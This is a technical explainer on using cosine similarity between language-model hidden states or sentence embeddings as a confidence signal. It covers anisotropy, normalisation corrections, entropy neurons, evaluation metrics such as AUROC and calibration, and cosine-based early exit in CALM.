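# Cosine similarity as a confidence signal in language models: internal states and external embeddings

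## What does it mean to read confidence from the angle between two vectors?

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. Researchers use it to estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be correct when nobody has checked it. The vectors are long lists of numbers. They can come from inside the model, which computes one for every word it processes, or from a second model that converts finished text into vectors. The result is a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right.

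A confidence score is useful because wrong answers read much like right ones. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the best cookbook by a person who probably does not exist. The model gave a title. When they asked how confident it was, it replied with an apology and the title of a real book by somebody else. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the technical reports of major model releases since GPT-4 and found none that measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

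### Hidden states and pooling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32). The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In models of about this size, it is often a list of 4,096 numbers.

A layer does not replace the state it receives. It computes another vector and adds it on. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, write this residual update as

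$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + g_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

where t is the token's position, ℓ is the layer, and g is whatever that layer computes from the token's own state and the states of the tokens before it. After the last layer the model converts the final state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

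A token's state can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token of a passage has a state that can draw on all of it. This is why so much work reads the state there. Kyriakou and colleagues read it at the last token of the question and at the last token of the answer. The state at the end of the question cannot contain anything about the particular answer that follows.

A 32-layer model produces 640 hidden states for a twenty-token answer, one per token at each layer. Pooling reduces these to a single vector. It can keep only the last token's state or average over all the tokens, either at a single layer or across several.

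### The cosine

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Suppose a token's hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the next layer adds (1, −1), so the new state is (4, 3). The dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If the layer had added (1, −7) instead, the new state would be (4, −3), at a right angle to the old one, and the cosine would be 0. The cosine is −1 when the two vectors point in opposite directions.

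Now suppose the layer adds (3, 4). The state becomes (6, 8), twice as long as before, and the cosine is exactly 1. Cosine ignores length, so a layer can change the state substantially while the cosine stays at 1.

A cosine is also not a percentage. Unrelated texts rarely score 0, because embeddings tend to point in similar directions, a tendency called anisotropy. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) used the cosine to compare a model's reasoning about drug side effects with an expert's. Passages about unrelated questions still scored between 0.30 and 0.40, even though the encoder was, according to the paper, nearly free of anisotropy.

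### Why a separate encoder

A sentence embedding is one vector that stands for a whole passage. Averaging a network's hidden states, which seems the obvious way to get one, works badly. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried it with BERT, a Google model that reads text but does not generate it. They computed the cosine for pairs of sentences that people had rated for relatedness, then correlated the ranking by cosine with the ranking by human rating. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, BERT's averaged output vectors scored 54.81 across seven datasets. The vector of the special token that opens every BERT input scored 29.19. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method that looks up a fixed vector for each word, scored 61.32.

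To fix this, they trained BERT further. They ran two sentences through two copies of BERT with identical weights, pooled each sentence into a vector, and gave both vectors and the difference between them to a small classifier. The classifier had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Training adjusted BERT's weights as well as the classifier's, using about a million labelled pairs. Where graded similarity ratings were available, they could instead train the cosine directly to match the rating. With triplets of sentences, they trained BERT to place an anchor sentence closer to its match than to a mismatch by a set margin. After training on the labelled pairs, the base-sized network scored 74.89.

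Newer encoders mostly rely on contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard recipe of training first on a large set of loosely matched pairs and then on curated pairs with deliberately difficult mismatches, followed by mean pooling and the cosine. Some of the paper's encoders began as text generators. In English at one billion parameters, a generator that had already trained on ten trillion tokens averaged 57.56 on embedding tasks after adaptation, against 54.77 for an encoder trained from scratch. An embedding is external when a separate model, with weights adjusted for comparing texts, processes the answer after the first model has written it, even if both models are the same kind of network.

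The model that wrote the answer has had no such adjustment. It was trained to predict the next token, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a pair of sentences in *LLM-based Embeddings* to show why that is a different goal. In one, a merger goes through after months of negotiation and the chief executive declares the deal done. In the other, a patient recovers and the surgeon declares the procedure done. Just before the word "done", both sentences are likely to continue in much the same way, so training can push the two hidden states together even though the sentences are about different things.

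The effect is large. On the STS Benchmark, one of the seven datasets that Reimers and Gurevych used, the last token's final state in Llama 2 7B scored 45.72, about the same as averaged BERT. Taking a weighted average over the tokens raised the score to 58.01. Putting the sentence in a prompt that asks for its meaning in one word, then reading the last state, raised it to 75.32 without any training. The model evidently contains information about meaning, but its plain hidden states are not arranged by meaning.

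This might not be a defect for estimating confidence. A state that training has shaped for prediction could contain information about how the prediction went that the finished text doesn't show, though this has to be tested empirically.

### Confidence, uncertainty, and what a high cosine might mean

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty, U(x), which depends only on the question x, from confidence, C(x, s), which also depends on a particular answer s. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). Suppose seven of ten sampled answers are G12C and three are G12D. The question has a single uncertainty value, while each answer has its own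 confidence value, which should be higher for G12C.

The average cosine similarity over all pairs of sampled answers can indicate uncertainty about the question, while the average between one answer and all the others can indicate confidence in that answer. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use the second average, with vectors from a sentence encoder. Lin and colleagues found that confidence predicted whether a given response was correct more reliably than uncertainty did. When *CritiCal* (2025) prompted models to state both, stated uncertainty tracked accuracy more closely on open-ended questions, and stated confidence did on multiple-choice ones. Much of the literature treats the two as interchangeable, as Shorinwa and colleagues do for simplicity, so it is worth checking which one an experiment measured.

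A high cosine also invites three quite different readings:

- **Settled computation.** The hidden state barely changes direction from one layer to the next, so the later layers seem to have little left to do. (Saturation is a related idea: the point after which further layers no longer change the model's top prediction.)
- **Agreement.** Several sampled answers to one question have similar vectors, so they probably have similar content.
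- **Correctness.** The answer is true.

The final hidden state encodes probabilities, so the layers can settle on a state that gives G12C a probability of 70% and G12D 30%. Sampled answers will then disagree even though the computation is finished. It is more worrying when the samples agree on a wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues aim their method only at errors that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample, and they say it does not help where a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats across samples persist, or even become more frequent, as models get larger. All four representative detection methods it tested had trouble with these errors.

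What a cosine can show depends in the first place on what is on either side of it.

| Comparison | Where | Vectors | What a high cosine shows most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with layer | Inside only | One token's hidden states at two layers | The layers in between barely turned the state |
| Token with token | Both | Inside: hidden states of different tokens. Outside: an encoder's vectors for single tokens in two texts | The tokens have similar representations in their contexts |
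| Answer with answer | Both | Inside: pooled hidden states of sampled answers. Outside: their sentence embeddings | The answers resemble each other |
| Answer with source or reference | Both | Inside: pooled hidden states of the answer and of the other text. Outside: sentence embeddings of both | The answer stays close to that text |

Comparing layers has no external version, because a finished text contains no record of the layers that produced it. For tokens, the best-known external version is BERTScore. As Bouchard and Chauhan describe it, BERTScore matches each token of one text with the most similar token of the other and averages the similarities. Only a comparison with a reference gives any direct evidence of correctness, and only if the reference is correct.

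The internal comparisons also require access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell a model as an online service often withhold. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues dozens of uncertainty methods by the access they need. Most of the methods that rely on agreement between samples need only the text, but EigenScore needs the hidden states of the sampled answers.

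### How to tell whether a score works

Suppose a model answers five questions and each answer's confidence score is a cosine. The correct answers score 0.97, 0.94 and 0.90, and the wrong ones score 0.92 and 0.85.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in five of them and lower in the sixth, where it scores 0.90 and the wrong answer scores 0.92. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

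Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and the observed share of correct answers. In the formal ideal given by Hu and colleagues, a fraction t of all answers with score t are correct, so a model with 70% confidence is wrong 30% of the time. The five cosines are poorly calibrated as probabilities, because they average 0.92 while only 60% of the answers are correct. The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by score, compares average score with accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences. With all five answers in one bin, the error is 0.32.

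Subtracting 0.3 from every score lowers the average to 0.62, close to the true 60%, but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Choosing 0.3 required knowing which answers were right. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) prefer AUROC for scores that are not probabilities because it does not depend on their scale. The same reasoning applies to cosines.

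A score can also be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If all five answers get a score of 0.6, the calibration error is zero but the AUROC is 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of this, and it happens in real experiments. On one set of questions, Kyriakou and colleagues included a baseline that used only the model's accuracy on the training questions. Its calibration error was 0.04 and its AUROC was 0.50. Their own trained method, tested in the language it was trained on, had a higher calibration error of 0.12 but an AUROC of 0.82.

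Several other scores can be used instead of cosines. Token probability uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote; *Circe* (2026), for example, averages their logarithms. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups those that imply one another, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for it over 30 combinations of model and task. A trained probe is a small classifier that learns from answers labelled right or wrong to predict correctness from a hidden state.

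## What can change a cosine besides confidence?

Suppose the hidden state behind one answer has a cosine of 0.99 between two layers, and the state behind another answer has 0.97. Besides confidence, that difference of 0.02 can come from the way layers update the state, the shape of the vector space, the vector length that the cosine discards, or the training that produced the vectors.

### Neighbouring layers start out nearly parallel

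A layer adds a vector to the state it receives, so the new state still contains the old one. Suppose the added vector is at a right angle to the state and r times as long. If the old state has length 1, its dot product with the new state is 1, and the new state has length √(1 + r²). The cosine is therefore

$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

This gives 0.995 for r = 0.1 and 0.981 for r = 0.2. An update as long as the state itself lowers the cosine only to 0.71.

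Assuming a right angle makes little difference when the update is short. If the update's length is a fraction r of the state's length, with r below 1, the cosine is at least √(1 − r²) whatever the update's direction. For r = 0.2, that minimum is 0.980. Any update shorter than about 14% of the state's length keeps the cosine above 0.99, a threshold some methods use to stop a model early.

The ratio r also depends on the length of the state before the update, so the cosine may rise with depth only because the state is growing. If the state has doubled in length by a later layer, an update of the same length has r = 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the cosine rises from 0.981 to 0.995.

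Updates from different layers can also partly cancel. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared updates in a Llama model. Updates that adjacent layers made to different tokens had an average cosine of −0.004, so on average they were almost exactly at right angles. On the same token, some layers partly reversed the previous layer's update, mostly with cosines between −0.15 and −0.25. If two updates each have r = 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each other, the cosine across both layers is 0.969, compared with 0.962 if the updates were at right angles. The difference is small, but it means that a correction makes the state look more settled.

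### Directions that every vector shares

One large shared coordinate can keep a cosine near 1 even when the other coordinates differ completely. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 0.990. Without the first coordinate they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0. Two unrelated tokens with the original vectors would therefore look almost identical. Similarly, a layer that changed a token's state from the first vector to the second would have replaced everything except the first coordinate, but the cosine between the two states would still be 0.990.

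Anisotropy often comes from a dominant coordinate like this one, which is so much larger than the rest that it almost entirely determines the dot product. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in three early models. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A high raw cosine therefore doesn't always mean that two vectors are unusually similar. One word's vectors in different sentences could have an average cosine of 0.95 and still be less alike than the vectors of random words, if those average 0.99.

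Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the problem to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they measured each coordinate's contribution by averaging its term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two layers of the language model XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed at least 99% of the average cosine. They then recomputed the cosines without the largest contributors. With one coordinate deleted in BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. With three deleted in GPT-2's final layer, they explained 23%.

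These coordinates had much less effect on the models' predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted probabilities hardly changed. The coordinates did respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Any confidence score that reads the state at the last token might therefore differ between two answers only because one of them ends in a full stop.

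Random hidden states also have high cosines in current models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models before any instruction training. The average cosine between random hidden states rose above 0.85 in the middle layers of every model, although in one it also dipped to 0.57 partway through. It reached 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. In four of the five model families it dropped sharply over the last two layers, the opposite of what Ethayarajh saw in GPT-2. A baseline from one model or layer is therefore a poor guide to another.

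At one middle layer of Qwen3-8B, two directions out of 4,096 held at least 98% of the variance. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a text's language from the hidden state. In layers where variance was this concentrated, a classifier given only the high-variance directions did no better than chance, while one given only the remaining directions was right at least 96% of the time. Those remaining directions barely affect a raw cosine. They could also hold information about correctness, though the experiment did not look for it. The Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models were among the most anisotropic and also the best at carrying skills from English to other languages, so anisotropy is not a defect in the model itself.

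The choice of vector matters as much as the choice of model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten unrelated sentences, on topics from cats to quantum mechanics, in Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state from token to token. The average cosine was 0.9999 with the final state as the sentence vector and 0.453 with mean pooling. Any signal in the final-state cosines therefore has to appear in the fourth decimal place. A cosine of 0.9999 is an angle of less than one degree, compared with eight degrees for 0.99.

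Separate encoders also vary. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 of them, including several plain language models used as encoders.

| Vectors | Average cosine between random pairs | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, final state | 0.9999 | *Lost in State Space* |
| GPT-2, mean-pooled | 0.996 | Parupudi |
| Qwen3-8B, single tokens at a middle layer | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
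| E5-large, a contrastively trained encoder | 0.696 | Parupudi |
| Qwen2.5-7B, last token | 0.572 | Parupudi |
| all-mpnet-base, a contrastively trained encoder | 0.016 | Parupudi |

E5-large has a higher baseline than Qwen2.5-7B, but its cosines are more reliable. Its largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance, against 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and 41% in GPT-2. A large coordinate that is nearly constant raises every cosine by a similar amount and mostly preserves their order, but one that varies can scramble the order, which does more damage to a confidence score. Parupudi found that the share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted how much other similarity measures improved on cosine, with a linear correlation of 0.95 across the encoders, compared with 0.69 for the average cosine between random pairs.

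### Centring, standardising and whitening

The simplest correction leaves the vectors alone and adjusts the number. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models. It subtracts a baseline b, measured for each model and layer, and can then divide by the room left above it:

$$c' = \frac{c - b}{1 - b}$$

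With b = 0.90, a cosine of 0.96 becomes 0.60. This makes scores easier to compare across models and layers, but doesn't change the AUROC within a single layer.

Centring subtracts the average vector of a large sample from each vector. If the first coordinate is always 10 and the others average 0, centring turns (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine falls from 0.990 to 0.

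Centring does not stop the large coordinate from dominating the cosine if that coordinate also varies much more than the others. Suppose it averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4, while the others average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and compare (14, 1, 0) with (6, 0, 1). Centring gives (4, 1, 0) and (−4, 0, 1), whose cosine of −0.94 is still almost entirely determined by the first coordinate. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which puts them all on a similar scale. The vectors become (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), and their cosine is −0.5.

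Standardising treats coordinates one at a time, so it misses a dominant direction that runs diagonally across many of them. Whitening handles this by stretching and shrinking the whole space until the variance is equal in every direction:

$$\tilde{h} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \bar{h})$$

Here h̄ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of coordinates varies together. A drawback of whitening is that it also magnifies directions with almost no variance, which may contain only noise. Inverting Σ for states with 4,096 coordinates requires more than 4,096 samples. A cruder alternative is to delete the few directions with the most variance.

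Timkey and van Schijndel tested several of these corrections against human ratings of word similarity. Standardising helped most consistently. Centring alone helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary a great deal. After correction, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so their apparent decline in quality had largely been an artefact of the cosine.

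Parupudi deleted the ten highest-variance directions from each encoder. On the nine encoders with concentrated variance, the average rank correlation between cosine and the correct labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Deleting ten random directions instead made little difference. On the ten well-spread encoders, deleting the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions held useful information. Measuring the geometry first is therefore better than whitening by default. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* measured it first and left whitening off in its main analysis.

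Averaged hidden states probably need centring more than single-token states do. Holmström and colleagues computed a score from each vector's five nearest neighbours by cosine. Centring changed that score by at most 0.010 for single-token vectors, but by up to 0.127 for sentence averages. Averaging tends to cancel what is particular to each token and keep what all the tokens share, so methods that compare sampled answers by their averaged hidden states are more exposed to this shared component than the single-token figures suggest.

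### What ignoring length loses

At the end of the network, the model has one vector w for every token in its vocabulary. A token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability, is the dot product of that vector with the final state h:

$$z = w \cdot h = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos(w, h)$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, both with vectors of length 1, and the state has a cosine of 0.5 with the first and 0.3 with the second. If the state has length 10, the logits are 5 and 3, and the first token's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If the state has length 20, the logits are 10 and 6, and the probability is 98%. The two states point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, but the second token's probability has dropped from 12% to 2%. Because cosine ignores length, a study of a state's path through the layers can get different results with a distance than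 with a cosine.

Real models normalise the final state before computing logits. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the state's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Doubling the raw state therefore has almost no effect on the logits. Confidence depends instead on how much of the normalised state's length lies in directions that affect the logits.

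*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that models use the normalisation to regulate confidence. Each neuron in the last layer adds a fixed vector to the state, scaled by the neuron's activation. Entropy neurons add vectors in directions that barely affect any logit. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. The added vector makes the state longer, so the normalisation shrinks the whole state more, and all the logits move closer together.

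If all of the earlier state's length of 20 affects the logits, adding a vector of length 34.6 in a direction that affects none of them raises the total length to 40. Normalisation brings the total back to 20, which shrinks the useful part to 10. This halves every logit, so the top token stays the same but its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. (Halving the logits is equivalent to doubling the temperature, the setting that makes sampling more random, and *INTRYGUE* (2026) describes entropy neurons in these terms.) The cosine between the old and new states is only 0.5, a turn of 60 degrees, even though the top token is the same. The cosine counts every direction equally, but the model's output depends more on some directions than others, so a turn of a degree or two in a direction that does affect the logits could swap two tokens that are almost tied.

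To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activity at its average and measured the effect on the model's loss, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons it made the effect much smaller, so most of their effect must pass through the normalisation. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, up to Llama 2 7B.

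Later work supports the mechanism but makes the neurons harder to identify. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) disabled three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. The entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by over 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm, disabling them changed neither. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B have smaller weights than other neurons, whereas those in GPT-2 have unusually large weights.

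*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training and concluded that these neurons cannot explain why a model's confidence changes. But its search started from the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, so it may have missed some in models like Llama 3.

### Can training leave the cosine arbitrary?

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus raised a more basic objection, based on recommender systems. These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of their vectors. If two items are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user is (2, 1), the predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying every item's first coordinate by 3 and dividing every user's first coordinate by 3 changes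 the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The predictions stay the same, but the cosine between the items becomes 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinate in the same way instead makes the cosine −0.8.

The predictions give no reason to prefer one of these cosines over another. Training may still determine the cosines, depending on how it penalises large weights. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, every such rescaling gives an equally good solution. In one special case, Steck and colleagues found a solution in which the cosine between any two different items is exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the cosines are unique but may still not be the best measure of similarity. The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same problem or a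 worse one, but they did not test any.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that this freedom disappears if training forces every vector to have length 1, because stretching a coordinate would then violate that constraint. Contrastive training usually imposes it by computing the loss on normalised vectors. Normalising after training doesn't remove the arbitrary stretch, which has already changed the vectors' directions. The paper's proof overlooks some special cases. For example, the two items above, scaled to length 1, can still be stretched into unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5. This is no longer possible with many vectors in varied directions, so the reply holds for sentence encoders trained on cosine.

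Some sentence encoders are trained without cosine similarity, including Sentence-BERT when Reimers and Gurevych trained it with a classifier. Stretching a coordinate in both sentence vectors stretches their difference by the same factor, and the classifier's weights can compensate. The cosine can therefore change while the classifier's predictions stay the same. Cosine still worked well on those vectors, so this possibility need not make it a poor measure in practice.

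For hidden states, Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the argument to any state that a linear layer reads:

$$h' = Dh, \qquad W' = WD^{-1}, \qquad W'h' = Wh$$

D can be any invertible matrix. Cain applied such changes to two small image classifiers. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of states moved by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other, and the nearest neighbours of many states changed.

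A language model allows less freedom than this. Every layer normalises the same running state before reading it, then writes back to it. Stretching the space would change the lengths used in the normalisation, and no fixed change to the weights could undo that for every input. The weights can compensate for a rotation, but rotations don't change cosines.

The exception is the end of the network. The final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Doubling the scale for one coordinate and halving the matching weights in the next matrix leaves the logits unchanged, provided the model does not also use that matrix to embed input tokens. Researchers, including Stolfo and colleagues, routinely make this kind of change by merging the learned scale into the next matrix before they start their analysis. A cosine between final states therefore depends on whether it is computed before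 or after the scale is applied, and anyone reporting one should say which.

The strict version of the objection mostly fails for hidden states inside a language model. A weaker version still holds, because next-token training rewards good predictions, not a particular angle between the states of two answers. As one would expect from such training, the dominant coordinates in GPT-2 and XLNet determined most of the cosine but hardly affected the predictions.

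### Answers that differ in one detail

An encoder trained on cosine avoids most of these problems, but it may still miss the detail that makes an answer wrong, such as the one character that separates KRAS G12C from KRAS G12D or the "not" in "is not approved".

Mean pooling can keep the cosine between two answers high even when they differ in a word that matters. If two twenty-token answers differ in a single token, and every distinct token has a vector of length 1 at a right angle to the others, the averages share 19 of 20 components and their cosine is 19/20, or 0.95. In a real encoder, a changed word also alters the vectors of the words around it. Training can teach the encoder to amplify differences that matter, but a given encoder may not have learned to do so.

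The best test among Parupudi's datasets is PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, often in a different order. "Adams succeeded Baker" and "Baker succeeded Adams" would be such a pair. The label records whether the two sentences mean the same thing. The rank correlation between cosine and label averaged 0.236 across the ten well-spread encoders. The average was 0.857 on the STS Benchmark, but that dataset has graded ratings, and the yes-or-no labels in PAWS limit how high the correlation can go. Question pairs from Quora are a fairer comparison because they also have yes-or-no labels, and the average there was 0.593. The encoders evidently rely heavily on which words are present.

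The evidence on negation is less direct. Two further datasets record whether one sentence follows from another, and Parupudi counted both contradictions and unrelated pairs as dissimilar. The correlations were 0.458 and 0.489. Negation is a common way to produce a contradiction, but these figures don't separate it from other differences between sentences, and none of the seven datasets isolates an added "not", a changed digit or a substituted name.

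Replacing cosine with another formula would not fix the problem. On PAWS, the best of five alternatives, including ones that compare only the rank order of the coordinates, improved on cosine by 0.000 for the well-spread encoders. With vectors like these, two sampled answers that name different mutations can still appear to agree.

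## Does agreement between layers show that the next token is settled?

A language model normally runs all its layers for every token, even for the last word of a stock phrase. Early exit saves time by stopping partway through once the next token seems certain. This requires a confidence score at each layer. One of the simplest is the cosine similarity between the token's hidden states at two neighbouring layers, where a high value is taken as a sign that the computation has settled. Researchers have mostly tested this score for speeding models up, so the evidence mainly concerns whether later layers would change the predicted token, and much less whether that token is correct.

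### Saturation

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state at each layer to rank the possible next tokens there. In one illustration, a single update moves "dog" from third place to first, ahead of "cow" and "cat". If "dog" then stays first through the last layer, that update is a saturation event.

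By this definition, nobody can identify a saturation event until the last layer has run, so an exit rule has to predict it from the layers computed so far. Geva and colleagues predicted it from the groups of neurons that contributed most to each layer's update. In a 16-layer model, exiting at the predicted layer gave the full model's token 94.1% of the time, and those exits saved about three layers. A linear classifier on the hidden state did about as well, so the state contains information about whether the top token will change. Using the cosine is an attempt to extract that information without training anything.

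### The cosine rule in CALM

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM), turned the idea into an exit rule:

1. Compute the token's hidden state at layers 1 and 2, and take the cosine between them.
2. If the cosine reaches a threshold λ, convert the layer 2 state into probabilities and output the top token.
3. Otherwise run layer 3, compare its state with layer 2's, and continue in the same way.
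4. If no layer reaches the threshold, use the last layer as usual.

When a token exits early, CALM copies its exit state into the skipped layers, because computing later tokens requires its state at every layer. CALM also trains the model to predict the next token from every layer, with more weight on the higher ones. Without this training, the intermediate states might not produce sensible words.

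The same framework works with other scores. One is the softmax margin, the gap between the two highest token probabilities at the current layer. Another comes from a linear classifier trained to predict whether the current layer's top token will match the last layer's. Schuster and colleagues compared these two scores with cosine similarity between layers, using a version of T5, Google's encoder-decoder model, with eight decoder layers. For each score, they chose a threshold that kept the average distance between the output text and the full model's text within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average number of decoder layers used per token.

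| Score | Summarisation | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between neighbouring layers | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |
| Softmax margin | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |

The cosine did worse than these averages suggest. On summarisation it ran all eight layers for essentially every token. On question answering it averaged 2.00 layers, the minimum for a rule that compares two layers, so it must have stopped at layer 2 almost every time. It did not separate easy tokens from hard ones on either task. Across the full range of thresholds, it often did worse than a baseline that ran the same number of layers for every token.

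The model could have stopped much earlier with no loss of quality. An oracle that stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's needed on average only 1.5 layers for summarisation, 1.3 for translation and 1.2 for question answering.

The cosine does take less computation than a softmax margin, which requires a score for every token in the vocabulary at every layer checked. On question answering, the cosine rule was slightly faster overall, with a speedup of 1.68 against 1.63 for the softmax rule, despite using more layers.

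Tang, Wang and colleagues (*You Need Multiple Exiting*, 2022) had more success with the same rule in a model that handles images and text. On judging whether a description fits an image, they cut the expected computation by 50% while accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.5%. They too had to train every decoder layer on the task, because the original model's intermediate states predicted the answer poorly. Their method beat several alternatives, but it could exit from the encoder as well as the decoder, so the result doesn't show that the cosine was the better score.

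### A threshold with a guarantee

CALM chooses its threshold by statistical testing. The user sets a tolerance δ, such as 0.1, and an acceptable chance of error ε, such as 5%. CALM then takes a set of n sample prompts and tries thresholds in descending order. At each one it generates every answer twice, once with early exit and once with the full model, and computes the average difference Ê between the two texts. A simple version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality:

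$$p = e^{-2n\,\max(0,\ \delta - \hat{E})^2}$$

This p-value is an upper bound on the chance of getting an average as low as Ê if the true average difference were above δ. If p is at most ε, the threshold passes and CALM tries a lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

Suppose n is 1,000 and δ is 0.1. At a threshold of 0.95, the average difference is 0.04 and p is 0.0007, so the threshold passes. At 0.90, the difference is 0.06 and p is 0.04, so it also passes. At 0.85, the difference is 0.07 and p is 0.17, so it fails. The difference of 0.07 is within the tolerance, but 1,000 prompts are not enough to rule out a true average above 0.1. CALM therefore uses 0.90. If no threshold passes, it runs the full model.

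With 95% probability, the chosen threshold keeps the average difference within the tolerance on new prompts of the same kind. This guarantee doesn't cover individual answers. It also holds for any score, even random numbers, because a useless score leads to a threshold so high that the model rarely exits early. The guarantee is therefore not evidence that the cosine measures confidence.

Agreement between layers also doesn't guarantee that the token is correct. The test above compares the model's early output only with its own full output, so it needs no correct answers. CALM's second version of the test uses reference answers, but it only limits how much worse the early output can be than the full output. A model whose full output is wrong half the time can therefore pass either test.

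### How narrow is the useful range?

In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) tested the cosine rule on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. They used 100 news texts and counted how often the exit layer's top token was the actual next word. The layers after the exit still ran, so an early exit could not affect later tokens.

| Cosine threshold | Next-word accuracy | Speedup |
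|---|---|---|
| 0.986 | 0.256 | 1.50 |
| 0.988 | 0.306 | 1.29 |
| 0.990 | 0.353 | 1.13 |
| 0.992 | 0.372 | 1.04 |
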